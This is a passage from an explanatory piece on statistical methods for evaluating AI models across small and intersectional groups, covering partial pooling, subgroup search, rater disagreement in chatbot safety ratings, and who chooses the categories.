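With 8 cases, the sampling variance is 0.02 and the weight is 0.0025/0.0225 = 0.11. The estimate moves 11% of the way from 80% to 50%, which gives 76.7%. With more cases, the group's own result counts for more:

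| Cases in the group | Weight on its own result | Pooled estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11% | 77% | 67% to 86% |
| 64 | 50% | 65% | 58% to 72% |
| 250 | 80% | 56% | 52% to 61% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 52% | 49% to 54% |

An estimate of 77% is reasonable even for a group of 8 where the model got half the cases wrong. If the model's true accuracy is 80%, it will get 4 or fewer of 8 cases right about 6% of the time, so about two in forty such groups would score that badly by luck. A true accuracy of 50% is a much less likely explanation, because it would be six standard deviations below the average. For a typical group of 8, the measured accuracy is off by about 14 points and the pooled estimate by about 5.

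### When pooling hides a real harm

The main objection to pooling is that it can hide small groups that really are unusual. If the model's true accuracy for a group of 8 is 50%, the pooled estimate will be near 77% on average, and an auditor may see no reason to investigate. Pooling reduces a group's expected squared error only if the group's true accuracy is within about $\sqrt{\sigma^2/n_g + 2\tau^2}$ of the average (16 points in this example). It improves the estimates for most groups but worsens them for the few that an audit most needs to find.

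Evaluators can pool a small group's estimate toward a better prediction than the overall average. For example, a model of the results can include effects for race and sex, plus interaction terms that let Black women's results differ from what those two effects predict. This helps when related groups are informative about the small one. But if a group has only 8 people, evaluators must estimate its interaction from those 8 cases, so pooling shrinks the interaction toward zero too.

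Another reply is to report intervals, but this helps less than it seems to. The pooled interval in the top row of the table runs from 67% to 86%, which excludes the true value of 50%. That interval depends on the assumption that no group is far from the average. *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality*, a simulation study, similarly cautions against expecting pooling to remove chance findings automatically, because this relies on assumptions that are likely to be broken. Evaluators should therefore also publish the raw result, 4 of 8, with its 95% interval of about 22% to 78%, so that readers can see how much the assumption changes the estimate.

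Only more data can settle the question. With 250 cases and the same measured accuracy, the pooled estimate would be 56%, and the problem would be obvious. Pooling can also help evaluators decide where to collect it. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a method for evaluating language models that partially pools results across test items and directs further runs to the items and tasks with the most uncertain results.

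Evaluators also have to decide which groups to pool. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) pools subdomains within each domain but keeps the domains separate, then weights the domains by how often people will use them. Under such a scheme, algebra results could inform an estimate for geometry but not one for contract law. The category scheme therefore affects the estimates even when pooling makes up for small samples.

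### Structured regression

Herlihy and colleagues' method, *structured regression*, lets a group's estimate draw on related groups. It predicts each group's result from a list of features $\phi_g$. Some features mark a single attribute, such as "Hispanic" or "aged 80 to 99," and others mark each of the 32 exact combinations. The list also includes explanatory features, such as the group's average number of hospital stays in the past year. The method chooses the coefficients $\theta$ that minimize

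$$\sum_g \frac{n_g}{\sigma^2}\left(\theta_0 + \theta \cdot \phi_g - Z_g\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

The first part measures how badly the predictions fit the measured results, giving larger groups more weight. The second part penalizes large coefficients. If λ is zero, the method returns the measured results unchanged, and if λ is very large, it gives every group the same estimate. The researchers chose the λ that gave the best predictions on held-out data.

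To test the method, they trained a simple model to predict which diabetes patients would return to the hospital within 30 days. They used a quarter of the records from 130 American hospitals for training and treated the model's results on the other 73,988 admissions as the true values. They then drew 20 samples of 5,000 admissions and compared several ways of estimating six measures, including accuracy and the share of patients the model would refer for extra care.

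Structured regression, ordinary partial pooling and the James–Stein estimator (an older method related to partial pooling) were all much more accurate than using each group's own result, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The three differed little from each other. Structured regression tended to be best for small groups, and partial pooling was slightly better for large ones. The 95% intervals from structured regression contained the true value about 95% of the time and were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones. This gain in precision is modest, so the method doesn't replace a larger sample.

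Herlihy and colleagues also tested whether particular features improved the fit. Race, age and gender helped explain differences in referral rates, accuracy and false positives, even after accounting for the explanatory features. The researchers detected no variation in false negatives, but attribute this to small samples and don't conclude that the model treated the groups equally.

These tests can check for interactions that single-attribute comparisons miss. In a second dataset, five commercial speech recognition systems had transcribed 4,282 recordings of Black and white speakers. When the researchers treated every recording as independent, they found a significant interaction between race and gender. But the recordings came from only 105 people. After averaging each speaker's results, the researchers found that race and gender each mattered, but no longer found evidence of an interaction.

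The tests can also show interactions that don't exist. In one simulated dataset, group results depended only on the number of diagnoses, yet the test showed a highly significant interaction between age and race. A positive result is therefore a reason to collect data on the combined group, but it doesn't prove that the group faces an extra disadvantage.

### Which people rate a chatbot as unsafe

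Small groups are also a problem when their members are judging the model. *Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 101,286 ratings of 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Between 60 and 104 raters from the United States and India judged whether the chatbot's last answer in each conversation was safe.

In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied enthusiastically. Of 23 Black raters, 70% called the answer unsafe, compared with 36% of 25 White raters. The 95% interval for this gap runs from about 7 to 61 points, so we can't estimate precisely how much the two groups differ from a single conversation.

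The researchers combined all the conversations in a *multilevel model*, which predicts each rating from the rater's demographic groups and adjustments for the individual rater and the conversation. The model partially pools the two adjustments, which helps keep one strict person with hundreds of ratings from making a whole group look strict. It hardly pools the demographic groups, because it puts only weak limits on their coefficients.

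The effect of gender varied by race. The table sums the published coefficients. A positive number means women were more likely than men to rate a conversation unsafe.

| Raters | Women minus men | Difference from White raters (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| White | +0.20 | |
| Black | −0.04 | −0.24 (−0.95 to 0.45) |
| Latine | +0.10 | −0.10 (−0.72 to 0.54) |
| Indigenous | +0.25 | +0.05 (−1.12 to 1.23) |
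| East Asian | −0.58 | −0.78 (−1.46 to −0.13) |
| South Asian | +0.70 | +0.50 (−0.07 to 1.08) |

For a typical conversation in the first round of ratings, these coefficients imply that about 33% of South Asian women would call the answer unsafe, compared with 13% of South Asian men. Among East Asian raters, the figures are 3% for women and 9% for men. An average over all women would hide these opposite effects. But only the East Asian interval excludes zero, and Homan and colleagues report that the model predicted ratings about as well without the interactions.

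An earlier version of the study, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), describes East Asian women as 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe. The later paper's coefficients support a gap in that direction only for the first of three rounds. In the third round, which used different conversations, the estimated probability of an unsafe rating is near 16% for both groups. The contrast between East Asian men and women is more reliable, although the model assumes it is the same in every round.

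The results for the smallest groups are much weaker. The study had ten Indigenous raters, and the earlier version estimates that their chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose 33 points, from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, compared with 11 points for White raters. The researchers also found that Indigenous raters without education beyond high school were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report content as unsafe, but the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71. Although each rater judged hundreds of conversations, ten people can't represent groups as different as Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders, whom the study merged into one category.

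The model gives estimates even for groups with nobody in them. Only one rater identified as nonbinary, so nearly every combination of race and nonbinary identity was empty. The estimated interactions for these combinations are almost all close to zero, but most of their intervals run from about −3 to 3 because the data contained almost no information about them. Someone who saw the estimates without the intervals might conclude that race made no difference.

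Homan and colleagues recommend recruiting more raters, even if each one then judges fewer conversations. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* did this for AI-generated images, with 630 raters, 21 in each of 30 intersectional groups. It found that the groups differed significantly in how severe they judged a harm to be, and that these differences varied with the type of harm. *Whose View of Safety?* also used intersectional groups of raters and found that the differences between them depended on context.

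### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

All of these methods start from a list of groups, but the worst-treated group may not be on the list. For each yes-or-no attribute, a subgroup's definition can require a yes, require a no or ignore the attribute, so d attributes give 3ᵈ possible subgroups. Ten attributes give 59,049 and twenty give about 3.5 billion.

Kearns and colleagues, who described fairness gerrymandering, designed a procedure for searching such a collection. They count a model as fair if every subgroup g satisfies

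$$\alpha(g)\,\beta(g) \le \gamma$$

where $\alpha(g)$ is the subgroup's share of the population, $\beta(g)$ is the distance between its acceptance rate and the overall rate, and γ is the tolerance. If γ is 0.01, a subgroup with 20% of the population can differ by at most 5 points, one with 2% can differ by 50 points, and one with 1% can differ by any amount. Kearns and colleagues weight by size because nobody can measure a tiny group reliably. But the weighting also means that a model can pass while rejecting everyone in a small minority.

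To find a subgroup that breaks the rule, the auditor trains a second, simple model to predict the first model's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If "Black and male" predicts acceptance better than guessing, the first model accepts Black men at a different rate from other people. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a subgroup that is treated unfairly is essentially as hard as *weak agnostic learning*, the problem of finding a rule that predicts somewhat better than chance when there may be no perfect rule.

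Under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient algorithm can solve that problem on every dataset, even for subgroups defined by simple combinations of attributes. Ordinary machine learning methods often do well in practice, but a search that finds no unfair subgroup doesn't prove that none exists. The amount of data is less of an obstacle, because the number of cases needed to measure all the weighted disparities at once grows roughly with the number of attributes rather than the number of subgroups.

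The auditor must also limit the search to subgroups with simple definitions. Otherwise, any imperfect model would be unfair to the subgroup of everyone it got wrong.

Developers can use the same search during training. One algorithm looks for the subgroup with the largest violation, another adjusts the model to reduce it, and these steps repeat many times. Kearns and colleagues tried this on a dataset about crime in American communities, with 18 protected attributes, and obtained models that still made useful predictions and were approximately fair across a large class of subgroups. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), follow-up experiments in 2019 found that common fairness methods often satisfied the rules for single attributes but left large violations for intersectional groups.

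*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced at about the same time, applies a similar idea to numerical predictions. A risk score is *calibrated* if, for example, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk have the outcome. This can hold overall even if the true figure among them is 20% for younger women and 40% for older men. Multicalibration requires the score to be approximately calibrated within every subgroup in a large collection.

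*Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure for comparing two populations, such as the people a model accepts and the people it rejects. The *maximum subgroup discrepancy* is the largest difference between any subgroup's share of one population and its share of the other. If Black women over 60 make up 2% of the people accepted and 7% of those rejected, their difference is 5 percentage points.

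The researchers proved a limit on how far the true value can exceed the measured one. With N cases from each population and d yes-or-no attributes, the excess is at most

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d + \ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The required sample therefore grows in proportion to the number of attributes, whereas for many other measures of the distance between populations it can grow exponentially. It can still be large. By this formula, guaranteeing an excess of at most 5 points with 95% probability takes about 78,000 cases from each population for 10 attributes and 142,000 for 20. The guarantee covers the worst case, so smaller samples may often be enough.

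In tests on US Census data, Němeček and colleagues searched up to 5 billion subgroups of at least ten people each. Their software almost always found the largest difference within ten minutes, and its estimates stabilized with far fewer cases than most other measures needed. Another measure, maximum mean discrepancy, did about as well in practice but doesn't identify the subgroup responsible.

The new measure shares a weakness with Kearns and colleagues' rule. When the two populations are the people accepted and the people rejected, a subgroup's difference in shares equals

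$$\frac{\alpha(g)\,\beta(g)}{a(1-a)}$$

where a is the overall acceptance rate. This is their weighted disparity divided by a constant, so both measures rank subgroups in the same order and both give little weight to small ones. An auditor who wants to protect a particular small group still has to name it in advance and collect enough data on it.

### Finding categories in the data

Sometimes the important distinction is one that nobody recorded. A model that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays may do well on patients who already have a chest drain, because the drain is easy to see, and miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. If the records don't mention drains, no combination of age, sex and race will reveal the problem. Researchers call such unlabeled subgroups *hidden stratification*.

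*Slice discovery* methods look for these subgroups automatically. They typically convert each case into a list of numbers that represents its content, group similar cases, and look for groups with unusually many errors. A person or a language model then describes what the cases in each of those groups have in common.

*EvalTree* (2025) does something similar for tests of language models, but produces categories at many levels of detail. It works in four stages:

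1. A language model describes the ability that each question tests.
2. Another model converts each description into a list of numbers.
3. An algorithm divides the questions into clusters with similar descriptions, divides those clusters again, and continues down to single questions.
4. A language model summarizes the ability that each cluster tests.

The result is a tree that might lead from "mathematics" through "geometry" to "calculating the area of irregular shapes." Evaluators can calculate a model's score at every point in the tree, so they don't need to choose one granularity in advance. They still have to decide how far down the scores are reliable.

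*EvalTree* builds its categories from the questions, so the tested model's errors don't affect where the boundaries fall. Slice discovery methods that use those errors to draw the boundaries are more likely to find patterns in noise. But with either approach, an evaluator who picks the lowest-scoring of hundreds of categories will usually overstate the model's weakness there, so that category needs to be retested on fresh data.

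To make that check fair, the evaluators should write down the category's definition first, then have someone who hasn't seen the model's answers decide which new cases fit. They also need to collect enough new cases. Suppose a model is 80% accurate overall but gets only 12 of 20 questions right in a discovered category. Detecting a 20-point shortfall from a known average takes about 31 new questions. But if true accuracies vary between categories by 5 points, as in the earlier example, partial pooling puts the category's accuracy at about 75%. If the true shortfall is 5 points, a test of 31 questions has only about a 10% chance of detecting it. A reliable test would need about 500, so evaluators who plan around the original gap could easily dismiss a real weakness.

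### Finer labels don't always make fairer models

The best categories for testing a model may not be the best ones for training it. In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) used California census data to train models to predict people's incomes or whether they traveled more than 20 minutes to work. They tried labeling Asian and Pacific Islander people as one group, as two groups (Asians and Pacific Islanders), and as more than ten, including Hmong, Cambodian and Asian Indian. They used each set of labels with an ordinary neural network and five fairness methods.

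The researchers measured fairness across the more than ten narrow groups, whichever labels they used in training, as the largest difference in true positive rate between any two groups. The finest training labels didn't always give the smallest difference. For travel time, Kearns and colleagues' method with only two labels reduced the difference the most, to 0.03 ± 0.01. Wang and colleagues suggest that a method may learn noise when groups are small, or that some groups are similar enough to benefit from sharing data.

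They also compared three ways of handling people whose recorded race was "Other": treating them as a separate group, assigning each person to the group of the most similar person, or leaving them out of training. Keeping them separate usually worked best for predicting employment, but no approach was consistently best for income. The researchers conclude that developers should choose training labels by experiment. For evaluation, they recommend reporting results for the finest groups available, with error bars, alongside results for the larger groups.

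In another experiment, the researchers tested whether data on related groups can stand in for data on Black women. They trained each model on a single group, using equal amounts of data, and tested them all on Black women. The score is the chance, in percent, that a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it.

| Trained only on | Income | Public health insurance | Travel time |
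|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 75 | 74 | 67 |
| White women | 77 | 71 | 63 |
| Black men | 75 | 73 | 64 |
| White men | 76 | 72 | 59 |

For income, any group's data worked about equally well. For public health insurance, a mixture of data on Black men and white women made up most of the shortfall. For travel time, even the best mixture did worse than data on Black women themselves, although the results were noisy. The experiment concerns training, but partial pooling raises the same question, since borrowing from other groups is safest if they resemble the small one. Evaluators can check that resemblance only if they have some data on the small group.

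## Who chooses the level of detail, and by what rule

Statistical methods can improve the estimates for the groups someone has chosen to evaluate, but they can't determine which groups to include. Evaluators can't always avoid that choice by requiring fair results under every reasonable grouping at once, because this is impossible under at least one definition of fairness.

### Fair to Asians, or to South and East Asians

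In 2020, someone gave PULSE, a program that sharpens blurry photographs, a low-resolution picture of Barack Obama, and it produced a picture of a white man. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, examined what fairness could mean for such programs. One of their definitions, *representation demographic parity*, requires a program to show people as members of their own group equally often, whichever group that is. If $x^*$ is the original face, $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction and $c_i$ a group, this probability must be the same for every group:

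$$\Pr(\hat{x} \in c_i \mid x^* \in c_i)$$

The invented results below satisfy the definition for three groups, at 70% each.

| Person in the photograph | Shown as white | Shown as South Asian | Shown as East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| South Asian | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| East Asian | 10% | 20% | 70% |

If we merge South and East Asians, the program shows Asian people as Asian 90% of the time but white people as white only 70% of the time. Raising the rate for white people to 90% would make the rates equal across the two broad groups, but they would no longer be equal across the three narrow ones.

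To see why, suppose every Asian person in the data is South or East Asian. Let r be the rate shared by the three groups and s the South Asian share of the Asian group. Let $e_S$ be the chance that the program shows a South Asian person as East Asian, and $e_E$ the chance of the reverse. Then

$$\Pr(\text{shown as Asian} \mid \text{Asian}) = r + s\,e_S + (1-s)\,e_E$$

Parity between Asian and white people requires this to equal r, so both kinds of error must be zero. Jalal and colleagues conclude that no program can satisfy the definition at both levels if blurry photographs don't always distinguish the two Asian groups. Strictly, a program could still satisfy the equation by turning every ambiguous Asian face white and then misrepresenting enough white people to equalize the rates, but hardly anyone would call that fair. The researchers also prove that only perfect reconstruction satisfies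 the definition for every possible grouping.

Merging groups widened this gap from 0 to 20 points. Merging can widen a gap only if it changes how some cases are scored, and here showing a South Asian person as East Asian is an error with three groups but a success with two. Scores change in the same way whenever a model's answer is itself one of the categories, as when it labels the type of harm in a transcript. Merging doesn't change whether an applicant was accepted, so a model that accepts 30% of South Asian applicants and 30% of East Asian applicants also accepts 30% of the merged Asian group.

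Jalal and colleagues recommend a different definition, which a program can satisfy under every grouping without knowing the groups. If 80% of the people who could have produced a given blurry image are white, the program should return a white face 80% of the time. But for a photograph too blurry to show anything, in a population that is 80% white, white people would see a face from their own group 80% of the time and everyone else at most 20% of the time. This would still be an improvement on PULSE, which turned 80% of cats into dogs when cats made up a fifth of the data, and only 2% of dogs into cats. An evaluator who adopts this definition to avoid choosing groups is still making a choice that others could dispute.

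### Where splitting could stop

For acceptance rates, parity among the narrowest groups guarantees parity among all broader ones, so an evaluator could try to split groups as finely as possible. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, argues that this approach has no good stopping point. Each new yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, and 30 attributes give more than a billion, most of them empty. If the splitting continues until every group is one person, the requirement no longer concerns race or sex. If it stops earlier, someone has to pick the groups, which brings back fairness gerrymandering.

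Kong imagines a company that trained a hiring algorithm on 25 years of its own records. The algorithm gives lower scores to Asian women, whom the company rarely promoted. It also scores Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees higher than Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees. The example raises the question of whether the second group of men also needs protection or whether their lower score is a coincidence.

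One rule is to divide people only by attributes that the law protects. Kong objects that the law can lag behind, as it did with sexual orientation and gender identity. Another rule is to use only groups large enough to measure, but a group may be small in the data because of the discrimination being studied. Some groups don't appear in the data at all. Airport security staff in the United States had to select "male" or "female" before scanning a traveler, so the recorded genders could not be used to measure how often the scanners wrongly flagged nonbinary people.

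A stopping point can be imperfect without being arbitrary, though. The company's history of not promoting Asian women is a reason to test for bias against them, and nobody has offered a similar reason for the West Coast graduates. Kong would answer that people with power decide which reasons count, which is a good argument for publishing the reasons so that others can challenge them. Evaluators can also treat finer splitting as a permanent obligation, reporting the groups they tested and adding others when someone presents evidence of a problem. They would then have to give up the claim that a model is fair to every intersectional group.

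### Who could choose

Several kinds of people and organizations already choose categories for evaluations. They know different things and have different interests.

| Who chooses | What they know | What may sway them |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | How people identify themselves, and which groups the law protects | Politics, and the wish to keep statistics comparable over time |
| Regulators | Complaints and past cases of discrimination | A preference for rules that are easy to check |
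| Developers | How the system works and where it has failed | Legal liability, publicity and cost |
| Standards bodies | How many developers' systems compare | The need for agreement among members, who may include developers |
| Affected communities | Harms that outsiders overlook | Recognition for their own group, while smaller groups may have no one to speak for them |
| Users | What they need a model to do | Narrow goals, or a model they already prefer |

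### Official race categories

Many American audits use the federal government's categories or a variation on them. In 1977 the Office of Management and Budget set a standard with five groups: American Indians and Alaska Natives, Asians and Pacific Islanders, Black people, white people, and Hispanics. In 1997 it separated Pacific Islanders from Asians, made Hispanic origin an ethnicity instead of a race, and let people choose more than one race.

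Arab American groups and others helped bring about the next change by campaigning for decades for a Middle Eastern or North African category, because official statistics counted their members as white. In 2024, after considering more than 20,000 public comments, OMB added the category and combined the questions on race and ethnicity. An audit that uses the new standard can detect a penalty for Arab applicants, which the older categories would have averaged into the results for white applicants.

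Adding a category doesn't settle who belongs in it. Meguerditchian (2026), in *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, gives 2024 estimates ranging from 3.1 to 5.2 million people, depending on how researchers count ancestry, race and language.

The future of the 2024 categories is in doubt. In September 2026, Trump administration officials proposed that the census stop asking about race (Wang, 2026, *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*). Brookings' *The Trump administration wants to eliminate census questions on race* warns that this would harm Native Americans' rights and funding, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warns that it could speed up wider cuts to demographic data. *Counting Race* (Mandapat, 2025) reports that Americans disagree about whether the government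 should ask about race at all.

The proposal could also affect audits of AI systems. Some American lenders are not allowed to ask credit applicants their race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses to check for discrimination. Those estimates rely on census data about the racial makeup of surnames and neighborhoods, and would become less accurate as the data aged.

### Are official categories the right ones?

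In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) object that fairness researchers treat race as a fixed attribute, although governments created the categories and have often changed them. Race can also mean how people identify, which box they tick on a form, how others see them or what they look like, and the same person can fall into different groups depending on which measure is used.

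Hanna and colleagues point out that the reporters who first analyzed the COMPAS records didn't know how the Florida county that supplied them had decided each defendant's race. The county might have asked defendants or relied on an officer's impression. In Narla's study, eight Asian and Native American defendants reversed the apparent effect of a fairness method, so the result depended on eight race labels of unknown origin.

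One proposed alternative is to let an algorithm find "race-like" groups in data on segregation. Hanna and colleagues reject it because "race still has power": people discriminate according to the existing categories, so measuring something else would miss the discrimination. They also cite Howell and Emerson, who compared five ways of measuring race in the United States and found that a five-category measure of how people identified themselves explained the most variation in income, housing and health. Official categories can therefore be useful even though they are historical accidents.

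Hanna and colleagues advise matching the measure to the process under study. In a résumé audit, a model can react only to what the résumé suggests about an applicant, so perceived race is the relevant measure. For a system that analyzes faces, skin tone may be better, and *Gender Shades* used it partly because racial labels are unstable. But results by skin tone alone don't show how a system treats a racial group whose members vary in skin tone.

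### New York City's 2% rule

Since July 2023, New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. Auditors must compare selection rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by both together. The district court in the General Motors case refused to consider the combined comparison. For each group, auditors calculate an *impact ratio*, the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. The city sets no passing score, but a federal guideline treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

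Auditors may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. If they do, they must explain why and publish the group's size and selection rate.

A minimum percentage is a poor test of whether a group is large enough to measure, and a minimum number of people would work better. With 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900 people, whose selection rate would have a standard error of about 1 percentage point, but with 500 applicants the auditor would have to include a group of 12, with a standard error of about 13 points. Including that small group can also change every other group's impact ratio. Suppose the tool selects 6 of the 12, or 50%, while the next-highest group has a rate of 40% and another has 35%. The last group's impact ratio is 35/50 = 0.70, but it would be 35/40 = 0.88 without the group of 12.

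### What practitioners say about where to stop

Developers understand their own systems best, but their staff often don't know which groups to test. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 people from 26 organizations who worked on algorithmic fairness or related policies. One, whose job was to expand their company's list of demographic categories, said the list could grow to 20 or even 100 and didn't know where to stop. Another said that "almost nobody feels like they have the authority" to decide which groups matter. Five attributes with four options each give 1,024 combinations, so some teams used customers' written complaints to decide where to look.

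Companies often chose demographic categories based on the data they had. Most had data on age and gender, but few outside employment, healthcare and finance had data on race. One participant said their team prioritized gender because they could do something about it.

Company policy also limited the choice. When one researcher reported that a product failed for a certain group, the policy team asked why anyone had tested for that, since the company had no policy on it. Other participants described a fear that finding discrimination without a plan to fix it would expose the company to lawsuits. These incentives favor coarse categories. Most participants worked for technology companies in the United States, so organizations elsewhere may face different pressures.

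The same influence affects categories of harm. The AIR scheme took its 314 risks from government and company policies, so a harm that those policies don't mention has no category. Standards bodies can reduce one developer's influence by agreeing on a common list, such as AILuminate's 12 hazards, but such a list can't reflect every buyer's priorities.

Independent evaluators may be more credible, as *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) notes, but they usually have less money and can see only a system's outputs. The paper adds that the people in a group may not want an evaluation at all, because a dataset that labels them can be used against them. Evaluators who consult a community should therefore ask whether to collect the data, as well as how to divide it.

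### Letting users set the categories

Another option is to let each user choose. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed 135,634 votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) on 53 models. They sorted the prompts into 8 broad categories, 53 narrower ones and 400 very narrow ones. They settled on 400 because more categories, though more specific, would have made the models harder to tell apart.

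About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software, so the overall ranking partly reflects what developers want. Rankings within the 53 categories usually resembled the overall one, but the correlation fell to 0.60 for data processing and analysis, where three of the eight Claude models were in the top five even though none was in the overall top 20. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses.

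The results for the narrowest categories are less certain. MiniMax-M1 won 92% of its decided votes on advanced number theory, 4.16 standard errors from its win rate elsewhere. This would be very strong evidence in a single planned test, but 53 models and 400 categories allow up to 21,200 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 0.7 results that extreme on average.

Jung and colleagues then built a website on which users can choose categories, give some of them more weight and read example prompts. Ten people with experience of AI used it to pick a model for a particular job. One, choosing a model for math lessons, excluded topics too advanced for the students. Another ignored a model's 100% win rate because it came from very few votes. The participants found the site useful, but the study didn't test whether they chose better models than they would have with an ordinary leaderboard.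 The researchers warn that users may choose categories that reflect narrow goals or their organization's biases. A vendor could also search for the weights that put its own product first.

### Three rules for dividing cases

One rule for choosing the level of detail is to split a category when its cases need different remedies. A healthcare worker told Andrus and colleagues about a model that predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for patients who spoke English as a second language. Staff found that part of the problem was a lack of information in Spanish. If they had removed language from the data to avoid discrimination, they would have missed a problem they could fix without changing the model. But evaluators often can't know the remedy until they have found the problem, and this rule gives a developer who doesn't want to act an excuse not to look.

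A second rule is to divide a category where the evaluator has a prior reason to expect a difference. Barocas and colleagues give the example of face detection, where poor lighting causes more errors for people with darker skin. An evaluator who knows this should test each skin tone in both good and poor light, because a test in good light alone would miss the problem. Having a prior reason also makes the evaluator less likely to choose a category because of a chance result. However, this rule can't reveal a problem nobody expected.

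The third rule is to divide as far as the data allow. This avoids meaningless estimates, but it leaves out groups that earlier researchers collected too little data on. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that small groups raise a moral problem as well as a statistical one, and a rule based only on sample size addresses only the statistical one.

The first two rules are better for deciding which groups to include, and the third for deciding how much to conclude about each. A group that matters should stay in the report even if it has only ten cases.

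Barocas and colleagues distinguish *exploratory* evaluations, which look for possible differences, from *confirmatory* ones, which test a stated hypothesis and account for other factors that could explain the result. They consider most well-known evaluations of this kind exploratory. Even a careful exploratory evaluation can mislead, as when the US standards agency NIST found that face recognition systems failed to match two photographs of the same person more often for Asian people than for Black or white people. NIST noted that the time between the photographs also differed among the groups, which may have affected the result.

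### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a clinic wants a model to flag urgent messages from patients. Its evaluators have 1,600 past messages that doctors judged urgent, and they expect two problems. The model probably learned from much more English than Spanish or Vietnamese, and speech recognition makes mistakes when it turns voicemails into text. The clinic could address the first problem by hiring bilingual staff to read messages and the second by having people listen to voicemails, so the evaluators categorize the messages by language and format.

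Before running the model, they publish these categories and one claim to test: that the model flags urgent messages at least 5 percentage points less often in other languages than in English. Anything else they find will be exploratory. Fixing the plan first matters because choosing a category after seeing the results makes a false finding much more likely.

The evaluators then report results at two levels. These figures are invented.

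| Category | Messages | Flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | 800 | 93.0% | 91% to 95% |
| English, typed | 400 | 95.0% | 93% to 97% |
| English, voicemail | 400 | 91.0% | 88% to 94% |
| **Other languages** | 800 | 83.4% | 81% to 86% |
| Spanish, typed | 300 | 92.0% | 89% to 95% |
| Spanish, voicemail | 300 | 77.0% | 72% to 82% |
| Vietnamese, typed | 100 | 90.0% | 84% to 96% |
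| Vietnamese, voicemail | 100 | 70.0% | 61% to 79% |

The gap between English and other languages is 9.6 points (95% interval 6.5 to 12.8), so the data support the claim for this set of messages. Barocas and colleagues recommend reporting both broad and intersectional groups, and simulations support using intervals that account for small samples. The evidence that two levels are better than three is weaker, but two are enough here because the narrower one matches the remedies.

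Next, the evaluators check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable groupings. English has the highest rate whether they merge Spanish and Vietnamese or keep them apart. The 4.5-point gap between Spanish and Vietnamese has an interval from about −2 to 11, so they can't tell which is worse. Separating typed messages from voicemails matters much more, because the gap between English and other languages is 3.5 points for typed messages and 15.8 points for voicemails.

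Half of the test messages are voicemails, but if 90% of the clinic's real messages are typed, the gap is 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 15.8 = 4.7 points, with an interval from about 1.6 to 7.9. The data would then no longer establish a gap of at least 5 points. The finding about voicemails holds whatever the mix, and the clinic could address it inexpensively by having a person listen to every voicemail that isn't in English.

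Regrouping changed the results for Iowa's counties, GPT-3.5's résumé scores and many others, which is good evidence that this check is worth doing. Jung and colleagues tried a version of it. They rebuilt their categories with six different numbers of clusters, twice each, and compared which prompts fell into the categories whose rankings differed most or least from the overall ranking. The groupings agreed on 86% of prompts, which is reassuring, but the comparison covered only the most and least unusual fifths of the categories, where agreement should be easiest. Evaluators also need to list the alternative groupings in advance, or they could keep trying new ones until they got the result they wanted.

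Finally, the clinic releases a result for every message. It can publish the message's language and format and whether the model flagged it, but not the message itself. The evidence for this step comes from particular cases. ProPublica, the news organization that investigated COMPAS, published its data and code, and other researchers used them to challenge and extend its findings. *Gender Shades* restricted its photographs to noncommercial research to prevent misuse, so companies that wanted to check their own systems had to build similar collections. The clinic also faces a trade-off between openness and privacy. Adding patients' ages would let others look for problems among older people, but a record of an elderly Vietnamese speaker's urgent voicemail might identify the patient.
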